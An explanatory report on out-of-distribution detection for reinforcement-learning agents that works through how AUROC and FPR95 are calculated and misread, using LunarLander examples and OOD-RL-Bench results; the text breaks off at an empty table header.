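# FPR95 and AUROC for out-of-distribution detection in reinforcement learning, and how to read near-perfect values

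## Detecting unfamiliar situations in a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. A trained agent tends to do well in conditions like those of its training but can behave unpredictably elsewhere, and its ordinary output doesn't show which situation it is in. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection attempts to warn of unfamiliar conditions. A second program, the detector, runs alongside the agent and scores how unfamiliar each moment looks.

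Researchers commonly grade such detectors with two metrics. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the detector's scores rank abnormal moments above normal ones. FPR95 is the share of normal moments that raise a false alarm when the detector is set to catch 95% of the abnormal ones. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and an FPR95 of 0. Published values are often close to these, but how much that means depends on choices made well before the metrics are calculated.

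### The agent and its episodes

LunarLander, a small simulated game common in this literature, illustrates the basic terms. A lander starts at the top of the screen with a random push and must land on a pad. At every step the simulator reports a *state*, which the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* documentation lists as eight numbers: two each for position and velocity, the tilt angle, the rate of rotation, and two flags for whether each leg touches the ground. The agent responds with one of four *actions*: do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine. The rule that turns states into actions is the agent's *policy*, now usually a neural network.

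The simulator then computes the next state and a reward. A *transition* consists of a state, the action taken in it and the state that follows, written $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. An *episode* is the full sequence of steps until the lander crashes, drifts out of view, comes to rest or reaches the step limit. A safe landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100, with smaller adjustments along the way for speed, tilt and engine use. A total of 200 points counts as a solution.

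One LunarLander agent will come up repeatedly in this report. For *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for comparing RL detectors, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained a policy for 210,000 steps, until it averaged about 230 points, and then froze it. The agent can therefore land, at least under the conditions it trained in.

### What a detector receives and returns

Before testing, the detector learns what normal operation looks like from a set of clean episodes (thirty in OOD-RL-Bench). It gets no examples of faults, because nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. For each new episode, it receives the states, actions and rewards but has no access to the simulator. It gives each step an *anomaly score*, which is higher when the step is less familiar.

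Some faults can make the lander carry out a different action from the one the policy commanded, but the record holds only the commanded action. If an engine jams, for example, the recorded action is still "main engine" while a side engine fires. The detector can then identify the fault only from the lander's odd motion.

A score becomes a warning only once someone picks a *threshold*, and the detector raises an alarm at any step whose score reaches it. One common recipe puts the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on a separate set of clean episodes. Every step then falls into one of four cells, which together form the *confusion matrix*:

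| | Anomalous step | Clean step |
|---|---|---|
| **Score reaches the threshold** | true positive | false positive (false alarm) |
| **Score stays below it** | false negative (miss) | true negative |

The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of anomalous steps that the detector flags, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of clean steps that it flags. Suppose a fault begins after 166 clean steps of a 500-step episode and lasts to the end. A detector that flags 300 of the 334 anomalous steps and 10 of the clean ones has a TPR of about 90% and an FPR of about 6%. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but cannot reduce either, so choosing a threshold involves a trade-off between misses and false alarms.

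What an alarm should trigger depends on the application. Mittag and colleagues list deferring, intervening and reverting to a safe controller. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an autonomous car that parks itself at the side of the road. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, describe a car trained on city streets that hands over to a human driver when it meets rural roads or extreme weather. LunarLander comes with a hand-written landing program that could serve as the safe controller, but it was written for working engines and might not cope with a jammed one. OOD-RL-Bench does not test responses to alarms, because its detectors score episodes only after they have been recorded.

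### What counts as out-of-distribution

In image classification, "out-of-distribution" (OOD) has a fairly natural meaning. A picture of a truck, for example, fits neither label of a classifier trained on cats and dogs. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, point out that RL has no such labels, since many different policies can be equally good responses to the same situation. They therefore defined OOD through the Markov decision process (MDP), the formal description of a task: its states, actions, rewards, starting conditions and *dynamics*, the rule that produces the next state from the current state and action. They count a situation as OOD when a severe perturbation has changed the dynamics. This excludes sensor noise and perturbations so slight that the policy performs as before.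 They would not expect a detector to flag such slight perturbations.

That leaves out much that an operator would want to know about, especially broken sensors. Nasvytis and colleagues kept the distinction but grouped both sides under the term generalized OOD detection. A *sensory anomaly* changes the agent's observations but leaves the dynamics alone, while a *semantic anomaly* changes the dynamics. For the lander, random noise on the altitude reading is sensory. Wind and stronger gravity, which the simulator has settings for, are semantic. A jammed engine is also semantic, because the same commanded action now leads to a different state.

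The split is based on where a fault enters, but its effects can spread beyond that point. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, made nearly the same distinction, calling the two kinds sensor-injected and dynamics-injected, and fed the corrupted readings to the policy. A lander that misreads its altitude fires its engines at the wrong moments, which changes its real flight path even though the physics is the same. Some events are both kinds at once, such as the hailstorm Nasvytis and colleagues describe, which obscures a self-driving car's cameras and makes the road slippery.

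More recent work mostly takes the broad view. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, count a deployment condition as OOD when any component of the loop between agent and environment diverges from the training setup. Steps that an agent produces under its training conditions are *in-distribution* (ID), or clean, and steps it produces after any of those conditions has changed are *out-of-distribution*, or anomalous. Experimenters label the steps by time, so every step from the *onset* of the fault onward counts as anomalous, including early steps at which a slowly worsening fault has barely altered anything.

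### Why detection in RL differs from detection in images

An RL agent's actions affect its later inputs. If the lander fires its main engine now, it will be higher and slower a moment later, and the policy will choose its next action from that state. An image detector, by contrast, runs on images collected in advance, and its output for one image doesn't affect which image comes next.

A fault can therefore affect later steps too. A jammed engine can eventually carry the lander into states it never visited in training, and these look unfamiliar even at steps where the jammed engine happens to be the right one to fire. But a capable policy may correct for a mild fault and return the lander to familiar states, leaving little for a detector to find.

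Successive states also resemble each other closely, so the 334 anomalous steps in the example above, which come from a single flight, amount to far fewer than 334 independent tests of the detector. Familiarity also changes during a normal episode, because a lander high in the air is in a different situation from one about to touch down. Mittag and colleagues note that the errors of learned models typically rise late in a sequence, particularly near its end or on contact.

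Real faults are correlated over time. Dust on a robot's camera lens distorts every frame in a similar way, whereas many early benchmarks used random noise drawn independently at each step. Nasvytis and colleagues argued that a detector checking one transition at a time can miss correlated faults, since each disturbance may be slight.

### Six detectors that recur

The detectors differ mainly in how much of the record they process at once. Mittag and colleagues usually use two of them to score single states.

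*Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a state lies from the average clean state, after allowing for how much each quantity normally varies and how the quantities vary together. The score for state $x_t$ is $(x_t-\mu)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(x_t-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the clean states, $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, and the small term $\lambda I$ keeps the inversion stable. For example, a modest tilt scores high if tilting is rare in clean flights.

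*Kernel density estimation* (KDE) places a small bump of probability on each clean state and adds the bumps together to estimate how common any state is. The score is the negative logarithm of that estimate, so rare states score high. Mahalanobis distance roughly requires the clean states to form a single ellipse-shaped cloud. KDE doesn't, but it works less well as the number of dimensions grows.

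Neither method is much help with a fault that leaves each state looking normal. If the sensors lag by ten steps, for example, each reading is normal but arrives late. Detecting this takes some context, which the *probabilistic ensemble dynamics model* (PEDM) of Haider and colleagues gets from the action. Several neural networks, each trained on a different resample of the clean transitions, predict a probability distribution over the next state from the current state and action. The detector draws many guesses from these distributions (200 from each of five networks in the original) and compares them with the actual next state. In the OOD-RL-Bench version, the score is the squared error of the closest guess, so it is high only when every guess is far from the actual next state.

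The other three detectors use a window of recent steps. The *time-series features* detector summarises the window with statistics such as means, spreads and step-to-step differences, and scores how far that summary is from the summaries of clean windows.

*DEXTER* (Detection via Extraction of Time Series Representations), from Nasvytis and colleagues, takes the same idea much further. By Aljaafari and colleagues' count, it computes 794 statistics over the window for each state dimension, or 6,352 for the lander's eight numbers. A separate isolation forest scores the statistics for each dimension, and DEXTER averages the results over dimensions. An isolation forest is a set of random decision trees that rates a point as anomalous if a few random cuts separate it from the rest. A variant, DEXTER+C, keeps a running total of how far the scores exceed their clean average and raises an alarm when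 the total passes a threshold, so weak evidence can accumulate.

The *Lyapunov-divergence* detector uses a method from the study of chaotic systems. It finds the clean stretch of flight most similar to the current one and measures how quickly the two diverge. Mittag and colleagues included it to detect faults that alter the local stability of a trajectory, but warned that noise and short records can make such estimates unstable.

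### How the two metrics came into RL

Both metrics came from image classification. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) asked whether a classifier's confidence could reveal unfamiliar inputs. The paper also coined the phrase "out-of-distribution detection", according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Accuracy is a poor measure of such a detector because, when anomalies are rare, one that never flags anything is nearly always right. Choosing a single threshold also fixes a particular trade-off between misses and false alarms. AUROC avoids both problems by summarising performance over all thresholds. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave a rough scale for AUROC in a footnote, rating 90–100% as "Excellent", but called the scale debatable and imprecise.

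Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, also reported AUROC but led with the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate (FPR95). They treated in-distribution images as the positive class, so their false positives were unfamiliar images that the detector let through. Under the convention defined above, a false positive is a clean step that sets off an alarm, so FPR95 can refer to two different error rates. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that swapping the classes leaves AUROC unchanged if the scores are also negated, but the swap can still change FPR95.

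RL researchers adopted AUROC first. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (2020), Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues plotted ROC curves for detecting unfamiliar states in a platform game, treating OOD states as the positive class. Danesh and Fern added detection delay and a false-alarm rate in 2021. Haider and colleagues paired AUROC with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies detected.

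In 2024, Nasvytis and colleagues described AUROC on individual transitions as the main metric of earlier work. They objected that it gives no rule for deciding when to call a situation OOD, so they also reported detection time. Both 2026 papers by Mittag and colleagues report FPR95 alongside AUROC, with anomalies as the positive class, but many RL results still include an AUROC without an error rate at any particular threshold.

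## How AUROC and FPR95 are calculated

Calculating AUROC or FPR95 requires a detector's scores for clean steps and its scores for anomalous steps. Suppose the clean steps scored 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the anomalous steps scored 3.5, 5, 6 and 7. Judging a real detector would take far more steps, but a small example keeps the arithmetic short. The detector correctly scored the anomalous steps higher than the clean ones, except that one anomalous step (3.5) scored lower than one clean step (4).

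### The ROC curve

A detector with these scores could run at many different thresholds. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for all of them. To draw it, start with the threshold above every score, so that no step raises an alarm. Then lower it past one score at a time and write down both rates:

| Threshold | Anomalous steps flagged | Clean steps flagged | TPR | FPR |
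|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The false-positive rate is on the horizontal axis and the true-positive rate is on the vertical axis. Passing an anomalous score moves the curve up by a quarter, and passing a clean score moves it right by a quarter. Here the curve goes up the left edge to 0.75, right to 0.25, up to the top, and then right to the corner. A perfect detector's curve would go all the way up the left edge before moving right. If the scores were unrelated to the labels, the curve would stay close to the diagonal.

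Only the order of the scores affects the curve. Changing the 7 to 7,000, or replacing every score with its logarithm, doesn't change it. This lets researchers compare detectors whose scores have different units, such as the squared distances of the Mahalanobis detector and the log-densities of KDE. It also means the curve doesn't show how far the anomalous scores are above the clean ones.

### AUROC as an area and as a share of pairs

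AUROC is the area under this curve. In the example, the curve has a height of 0.75 over the first quarter of the horizontal axis and 1 over the rest. The area is therefore $0.25 \times 0.75 + 0.75 \times 1 = 15/16$, or about 0.94.

There is a second way to get the same number, and it is easier to interpret. Pair every anomalous step with every clean step, which gives $4 \times 4 = 16$ pairs, and count the pairs in which the anomalous step has the higher score. Only one pair fails, the 3.5 against the 4, so the share is again 15/16. For $n$ anomalous scores $a_i$ and $m$ clean scores $c_j$, the formula is

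$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\mathbf{1}[a_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = c_j]\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The two calculations agree because the curve moves right once for each clean score, and its height at that point is the share of anomalous scores that exceed that clean score. The area under the curve is the average of these heights, so it equals the share of all clean-anomalous pairs in which the anomalous step scores higher. In the example, the height is 3/4 for the clean step that scored 4 and 1 for each of the others, which gives an average of 15/16.

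A full-length episode in OOD-RL-Bench has 334 anomalous steps. Comparing them with 334 clean steps gives 111,556 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.999 means about 112 of them are in the wrong order. Those errors could all come from one clean step with an unusually high score, just above those of 112 anomalous steps, or from one anomalous step that scored lower than a third of the clean ones.

### The threshold behind FPR95

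AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that no operator would choose, while FPR95 uses a single threshold. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, argued that a single strict threshold makes it easier to compare strong detectors. Their method fine-tunes an image classifier on a large collection of unrelated images to make it less confident on unfamiliar ones. For a classifier of house-number photographs, the gain in AUROC looks small, from 98.0% to 100.0% (after rounding), but FPR95 fell from 6.3% to 0.1%.

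With anomalies as the positive class, the calculation has four steps:

1. Sort the $n$ anomalous scores from highest to lowest.
2. Find $k$, the smallest whole number that is at least $0.95n$.
3. Set the threshold to the $k$-th score in the sorted list. This is the largest threshold that still catches at least 95% of the anomalies.
4. Calculate the share of clean scores at or above that threshold.

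In the example, catching three of the four anomalies gives a true-positive rate of only 75%, so the threshold must drop to 3.5 to include the last one. One of the four clean scores is at or above 3.5, so FPR95 is 1/4. For an episode with 334 anomalous steps, $k$ is 318, so the threshold may miss up to 16 of them.

Mittag and colleagues choose the threshold for OOD-RL-Bench by the same rule. The software library pytorch-ood computes FPR95 from the ROC curve by moving along the list of true-positive rates until it reaches the target, then returning the false-positive rate at that point (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*). The 95% target is a convention, and Hendrycks and colleagues used it for images but reported FPR90 for text.

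### Tied scores

Suppose the lowest anomalous step had scored 4 instead of 3.5, the same as the highest clean step. The tied pair would count as half, raising AUROC to 15.5/16, or about 0.97. Both steps would be flagged at the same threshold, so the curve would move diagonally from (0, 0.75) to (0.25, 1). FPR95 would stay at 0.25, because any threshold that catches the anomalous 4 also flags the clean 4. A program that interpolates along the diagonal would report 0.20 instead, although no threshold produces that combination of rates.

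Ties can cause larger errors if a program counts anomalous and clean scores by different rules. If a broken detector gives every step a score of 0, a threshold of 0 catches all the anomalies because their scores are at or above it. If the program counts only clean scores strictly above 0 as false positives, it finds none and reports a perfect FPR95 of 0. Applying the same rule to both sets of scores gives the correct value, 1.

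Published definitions are often loose about scores that tie with the threshold. Mittag and colleagues describe FPR95 as the fraction of clean scores "exceeding" the threshold, which would exclude ties if taken literally. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines a detector that rejects an image scoring exactly at the threshold, but its confusion matrix counts the same image as accepted.

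This hardly matters for scores with many decimal places, which rarely tie, but some detectors produce ties often. CUSUM (cumulative sum), a detector in OOD-RL-Bench, keeps a running total of deviations from normal that cannot fall below zero. When deviations are small, both clean and anomalous steps can score exactly 0. If more than 5% of the anomalous steps score 0, the threshold has to drop to 0 and every clean step becomes a false alarm. CUSUM's worst average FPR95 for any fault was 0.992, which is worse than guessing, but the benchmark's results don't show whether ties were the reason.

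### Guessing and small samples

If a detector's scores are unrelated to the labels, a random anomalous step outscores a random clean step half the time, so AUROC is about 0.5. A threshold that catches 95% of the anomalies will also flag about 95% of the clean steps, so FPR95 is about 0.95. An FPR95 of 0.50 is therefore much better than guessing, although an AUROC of 0.50 is not.

Real detectors sometimes score near these values. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that a Mahalanobis detector for a general-purpose image classifier had an AUROC of 52.65% and an FPR95 of 97% on the iNaturalist collection of nature photographs. On a set of unfamiliar scenes its AUROC was 42.41%, so it usually rated the unfamiliar images as more normal than the familiar ones. On close-up pictures of textures, the same detector had an AUROC of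 85.01%.

The value of 0.95 for guessing holds only for large samples. With $n$ anomalous scores and no real difference between the classes, a clean score is equally likely to fall into any of the $n+1$ gaps between and around them. In $k$ of those gaps it lies above the threshold, so the average FPR95 is $k/(n+1)$:

| Anomalous steps | Anomalies the threshold must catch | Average FPR95 from guessing |
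|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.90 |
| 334 | 318 | 0.95 |

A detector tested on only a few anomalous steps can therefore seem better than guessing when it isn't. With fewer than 20 anomalous steps, the FPR95 threshold has to catch all of them, so the lowest anomalous score sets the threshold. If the 3.5 in the example had been 0, FPR95 would have risen from 0.25 to 1, while AUROC would have fallen only from 0.94 to 0.75.

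The number of clean steps also limits the precision of FPR95. With four clean steps, FPR95 cannot take any value between 0 and 0.25. With 334 clean steps and no false alarms, FPR95 is 0, but the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 1%, even if the steps were independent and the threshold were fixed in advance. Steps from the same flight are far from independent, so the uncertainty is larger.

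An FPR95 below 0.95 doesn't prove that a detector ranks well overall. One of the faults in OOD-RL-Bench distorts the lander's motion only at steps where the policy commands the main engine. Mittag and colleagues found that the time-series features detector had the lowest FPR95 on this fault, 0.764, but its AUROC was only 0.489. PEDM ranked the steps better, with an AUROC of 0.636, but its FPR95 was 0.876. FPR95 depends only on how many clean steps score above the threshold that detects 95% of anomalies, and a detector can do slightly better than guessing at that threshold while doing worse at others.

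### Two conventions for the positive class

All these calculations treat anomalies as the positive class. Papers on image classification usually do the reverse, as Liang and colleagues did and as Zhu and colleagues do in both of their 2022 papers. The two versions of FPR95 are:

- **Anomalies positive:** the share of clean inputs flagged, at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies. This is a false-alarm rate.
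- **Normal inputs positive:** the share of anomalies accepted, at the threshold that accepts 95% of clean inputs. This is a miss rate.

You can't reliably tell which version a paper uses from its field or its citations. Hendrycks and colleagues worked mainly on images and called anomalies positive, as did Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019) in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Mittag and colleagues cite Liang's paper as a precedent for FPR95 but calculate the false-alarm rate, whereas Liang's figures are miss rates.

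*Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the image literature, defines FPR95 as the share of unfamiliar samples that a detector classifies as normal, then describes it as an indication of a model's "propensity for false alarms". This wording can mislead, because in ordinary usage those errors are missed alarms.

A pair of published numbers shows how easy the confusion is. Both come from Hendrycks and Gimpel's confidence-based detector, and both involve CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Liang and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 34.7% for it, and Hendrycks and colleagues reported 34.9%. Liang's figure means that the detector accepted about a third of the *unfamiliar* images. In the other paper, the detector flagged about a third of the *normal* ones. (The networks and the unfamiliar images also differed, so the near match is a coincidence.)

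Notation that names the class behind each rate would prevent this. The supplement to *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023), for example, writes the metric as FPR(S-OOD)@TPR(ID)=95, where S-OOD stands for images from classes outside the training set.

AUROC does not have this problem, because swapping the classes and reversing the scores does not change whether a pair is ranked correctly. If the anomalous step had the higher anomaly score, the clean step now has the higher normality score. If a program makes only one of the two changes, the example's AUROC of 15/16 becomes 1/16. A value that far below 0.5 usually indicates a sign error.

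Both versions of FPR95 can be read from a single ROC curve that treats anomalies as the positive class. The false-alarm version is the false-positive rate at which the curve first reaches a true-positive rate of 0.95. The miss-rate version is one minus the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.05. The two versions measure different parts of the curve, so they need not be equal, although both are 1/4 in the eight-step example.

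### How far apart the two versions can be

In a hypothetical test with 1,000 clean steps and 1,000 anomalous ones, 900 of the anomalous steps score higher than every clean step. The other 100 have scores distributed like those of the clean steps. The early steps of a slowly worsening fault could score this way.

The detector ranks the 900 obvious anomalies above in-distribution samples in all comparisons and the 100 hidden ones above them in half of their comparisons, so AUROC is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$.

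When anomalies are the positive class, the threshold must catch 950 of them. The obvious anomalies supply 900, so the other 50 must come from the hidden group. Catching those 50, which are half of the hidden group, requires lowering the threshold to the median clean score. The threshold then flags half of the clean steps, so FPR95 is about 0.50.

With normal steps as the positive class, the detector only has to accept 950 of the clean steps, so the threshold sits near the top of the clean scores. All 900 obvious anomalies score above it, but about 95 of the 100 hidden ones score below it, and the detector accepts them. FPR95 is therefore about 95 out of 1,000, or 0.095.

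Now suppose instead that 100 of the clean steps score like anomalies and the other 900 score lower than every anomaly. A learned model of the lander's motion might produce these scores if it predicted poorly around touchdown. AUROC is still 0.95, but the two versions of FPR95 swap values. Catching 950 anomalies now flags only about 95 clean steps, while accepting 950 clean steps requires a threshold in the middle of the anomalous scores, which misses half of the anomalies.

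| | AUROC | FPR95, anomalies positive (clean steps flagged) | FPR95, normal steps positive (anomalies accepted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of anomalies score like clean steps | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.095 |
| 10% of clean steps score like anomalies | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.50 |

The versions also grow at different rates as the share $q$ of anomalies that look clean increases. The miss-rate version is $0.95q$. The false-alarm version is 0 while $q$ is at most 5%, because the threshold only has to detect 95% of anomalies, and $1 - 0.05/q$ after that. When $q$ rises from 6% to 20%, the miss-rate version rises from 0.057 to 0.19 and the false-alarm version from 0.17 to 0.75.

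### Which threshold an operator could set

The two versions also require different data to set the threshold. Accepting 95% of clean steps requires only clean scores, so an operator can set the threshold with the 95th-percentile recipe and use it for any fault. This threshold raises a false alarm on about one clean step in 20, or about 25 times in a clean 500-step flight.

Setting a threshold that catches 95% of anomalies requires the anomalies' own scores, which aren't available for a fault that hasn't happened yet. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues set the threshold from the anomalous scores of the episode being tested, so it can differ between faults and even between flights. Their FPR95 measures how well a detector separates normal from anomalous data, but it doesn't predict how often the detector would raise false alarms in service, where one threshold, set beforehand on clean data,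 has to be used for all faults and flights.

In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) noted that a small change in the threshold can sometimes greatly affect a detector's performance. Because anomalies are scarce, they proposed using misclassified normal images in place of unfamiliar ones. RL has no such labels, so this method has no direct equivalent there. DeVries and Taylor also tested detectors on a pool of several unfamiliar image collections, because a deployed detector would face them all with a single threshold.

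Anomalies can play a part in building a detector even when its threshold is set only on normal data. Liang and colleagues set their threshold to accept 95% of normal images, but their method had two other settings. They chose these by holding out 1,000 images from each unfamiliar collection and picking the values that gave the lowest FPR95 on those images. They then tested the detector on the rest of that collection. Hendrycks and colleagues declined to compare their results directly with Liang's for this reason.

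### Precision and the balance of classes

Many papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC, or AUPR in many image papers). *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, and *recall* is another name for the true-positive rate. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls, and a perfect detector has an area of 1. AUPRC depends on how common the positive class is, because adding clean steps adds false alarms and lowers precision. A detector that guesses at random scores roughly the share of positives in the test, which is 0.5 when the classes are equal, 0.668 on an OOD-RL-Bench episode with 334 anomalous steps out of 500, and about 0.17 in the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, which had one anomaly for every five normal inputs. In the example where 10% of clean steps score like anomalies, AUPRC is 0.91 with equal classes but 0.67 with five clean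 steps per anomaly, although AUROC is 0.95 both times. The choice of positive class matters here too, so Liang and colleagues reported AUPR once for each class.

Side by side, the three metrics can hint at where a detector goes wrong. Mittag and colleagues report these averages for two combinations of detector and fault, with equal numbers of clean and anomalous steps:

| | AUROC | AUPRC | FPR95 (anomalies positive) |
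|---|---|---|---|
| KDE, jammed engine | 0.919 | 0.941 | 0.509 |
| PEDM, altered dynamics | 0.927 | 0.883 | 0.170 |

The AUROCs are almost equal, but KDE has the better AUPRC and PEDM has by far the better FPR95. The 10% examples show the same pattern. With equal classes, hidden anomalies give an AUPRC of 0.97 and an FPR95 of 0.50, while clean steps that look anomalous give 0.91 and 0.095. This suggests that KDE's highest scores nearly all belong to real anomalies but that it misses some jammed-engine steps entirely, perhaps those before the lander has drifted anywhere unusual. PEDM probably gives a few clean steps very high scores. That would be consistent with its slow alarms, which took an average of 297 steps to react to the altered dynamics when the threshold was the highest score from a separate set of clean steps. However, the averages cover only 20 episodes each, and plots of the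 individual scores would be a better test.

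## Turning an agent's episodes into scores to compare

The worked examples above started from two finished lists of scores, one clean and one anomalous. A test in reinforcement learning starts from recorded episodes, and the experimenter has to decide what gets a score, which scores count as anomalous and where the clean scores come from. The source of the clean scores matters most, because with a poor choice, a detector that only counts steps can get a perfect AUROC and FPR95.

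### What gets a score

A detector may score a single state (as with Mahalanobis distance), a transition (PEDM) or a window of recent steps (DEXTER). DEXTER uses ten-step windows, as does DEEDEE, which Aljaafari and colleagues proposed. For each state dimension, DEEDEE computes only the average over the window and a measure of how close the latest value is to the others.

Whatever the unit, the benchmark assigns each score to one time step, normally the latest one the detector has seen. The window for the first anomalous step contains one anomalous state and nine clean ones, and the tenth window after onset is the first with no clean states. In OOD-RL-Bench this affects 9 of 334 anomalous steps, or 2.7%, which is within the 5% that FPR95 allows a detector to miss. Averaging over the last 20 scores, as one detector described below does, affects 19 steps, or 5.7%. If the fault is weak, those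 diluted steps alone can lower the FPR95 threshold.

Short anomalies make this worse. Nasvytis and colleagues start the anomaly at a random step, which can be as late as about five steps before the episode ends. In that case, even the last window is about half clean. DEXTER and DEEDEE also average their scores over the state dimensions, so a fault in one of the lander's eight readings changes only one of the eight numbers averaged.

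### Labels that follow the clock

Aljaafari and colleagues label steps in the usual way. In each of their 100 test episodes, an anomaly begins partway through and lasts until the end. They label every transition before the onset as in-distribution and every transition after it as out-of-distribution.

"Clean" data in these tests can contain noise. In the procedure adopted from Nasvytis and colleagues, some agents train with random noise that is independent from step to step, and the same noise is present before the onset. At the onset, the noise stays equally strong, but each step's noise starts to depend on noise from earlier steps, so a detector can't succeed just by noticing that noise has appeared.

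The labels depend only on time, so within each episode the early steps are labeled clean and the late ones anomalous.

### A detector that only counts steps

*Within-episode evaluation* compares the scores after onset with the scores before onset in the same episode. Suppose a detector's score is the step number. In a 500-step episode with its onset at step 166, the clean steps score 0 to 165 and the anomalous steps score 166 to 499. Every anomalous score is higher than every clean one, so AUROC is 1 and FPR95 is 0. The values would be the same if the steps were labelled this way but no fault had been injected.

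Real detectors often show *score drift*, meaning that their scores rise or fall during a normal episode. For example, a learned model's errors may rise or fall around touchdown. If the scores rise late in an episode, within-episode evaluation credits the detector as if it had found something wrong.

Choosing a random onset for each episode doesn't solve the problem. The step counter still gets an AUROC of 1 within each episode. If the experimenter pools the steps of many episodes whose onsets are spread evenly, the counter's AUROC falls only to 5/6, or about 0.83, because late steps are still more likely to be labeled anomalous. Its FPR95 rises to about 0.60.

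Drift might affect some published results. On Pusher, a task with a simulated robot arm, Aljaafari and colleagues report an AUROC of exactly 0.85 for DEXTER in seven of ten combinations of anomaly and strength. A detector that mostly tracked time would produce such uniform values, but faults that all disturb the arm in similar ways might too. Only running the detector on clean episodes could distinguish the two explanations.

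Researchers who study time-series anomalies encountered this problem earlier. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) called it run-to-failure bias. In several popular datasets, the anomalies cluster near the end, so an algorithm that always flags the last point has an excellent chance of being right. *PaAno* (2026), which introduces a time-series detector, still lists anomalies that occur only at the end as a flaw of common benchmarks.

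*Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024), a survey, points out that the bias may be intrinsic to the task, because systems are more likely to run normally and then fail than the other way round. This fairly describes machines that wear out, but an operator also needs a warning if the engine jams at step 20, and a detector that relies on drift would not give one.

### Comparing the same steps of a clean twin

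*Matched-time evaluation* takes the clean scores from a second episode. For each faulty episode, the experimenter obtains a clean twin with the same random seed, then compares the scores from steps 166 to 499 of the two episodes. This method does not use scores from before the onset.

The step counter now gives both lists the same 334 scores, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5, the same as random guessing. A threshold that flags 318 of the anomalous steps also flags 318 of the clean ones, so its FPR95 is about 0.95, which also matches guessing.

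| Step counter, 500-step episode | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Within-episode evaluation | 1 | 0 |
| Matched-time evaluation | 0.5 | 0.95 |

Mittag and colleagues reported both kinds of AUROC for OOD-RL-Bench in July 2026. They ran eight detectors on LunarLander against nine kinds of fault, with 20 faulty episodes for each kind. Averaged over the nine faults, the Lyapunov-divergence detector's within-episode (or "raw") AUROC was 0.901, not far behind PEDM's 0.935. At matched times, PEDM's AUROC fell to 0.874, while the Lyapunov detector's fell to 0.539, ranking it seventh of the eight. Both calculations used the same detectors, faults and faulty episodes, and differed only in the clean scores.

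### Measuring drift with false labels

An experimenter can also measure drift directly with a *null baseline*. They take clean episodes, label every step from 166 onward as anomalous although nothing happened, and calculate the within-episode AUROC. A detector without drift should average about 0.5.

The Lyapunov detector averaged 0.812, with a 95% interval from 0.761 to 0.865. This means that on flights with no fault, a random step from the last two thirds scored higher than a random step from the first third about 81% of the time. PEDM and four other detectors averaged between 0.64 and 0.68. KDE averaged 0.376, so later steps tended to score lower, perhaps because the lander is often in a few familiar states near the pad late in a normal flight. Within-episode evaluation would therefore make KDE look worse than it is.

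Mittag and colleagues use the null baseline to adjust the raw value:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{adj}} = \min\bigl(1,\ \max(0,\ \text{AUROC}_{\text{raw}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{null}} + 0.5)\bigr)$$

The formula subtracts whatever the detector scored on false labels, adds back the 0.5 expected from guessing, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. For the step counter it gives $1 - 1 + 0.5 = 0.5$, which is correct. Applying it to the averages for the two real detectors gives a mixed picture:

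| | Raw AUROC | Null AUROC | Adjusted AUROC | Matched-time AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
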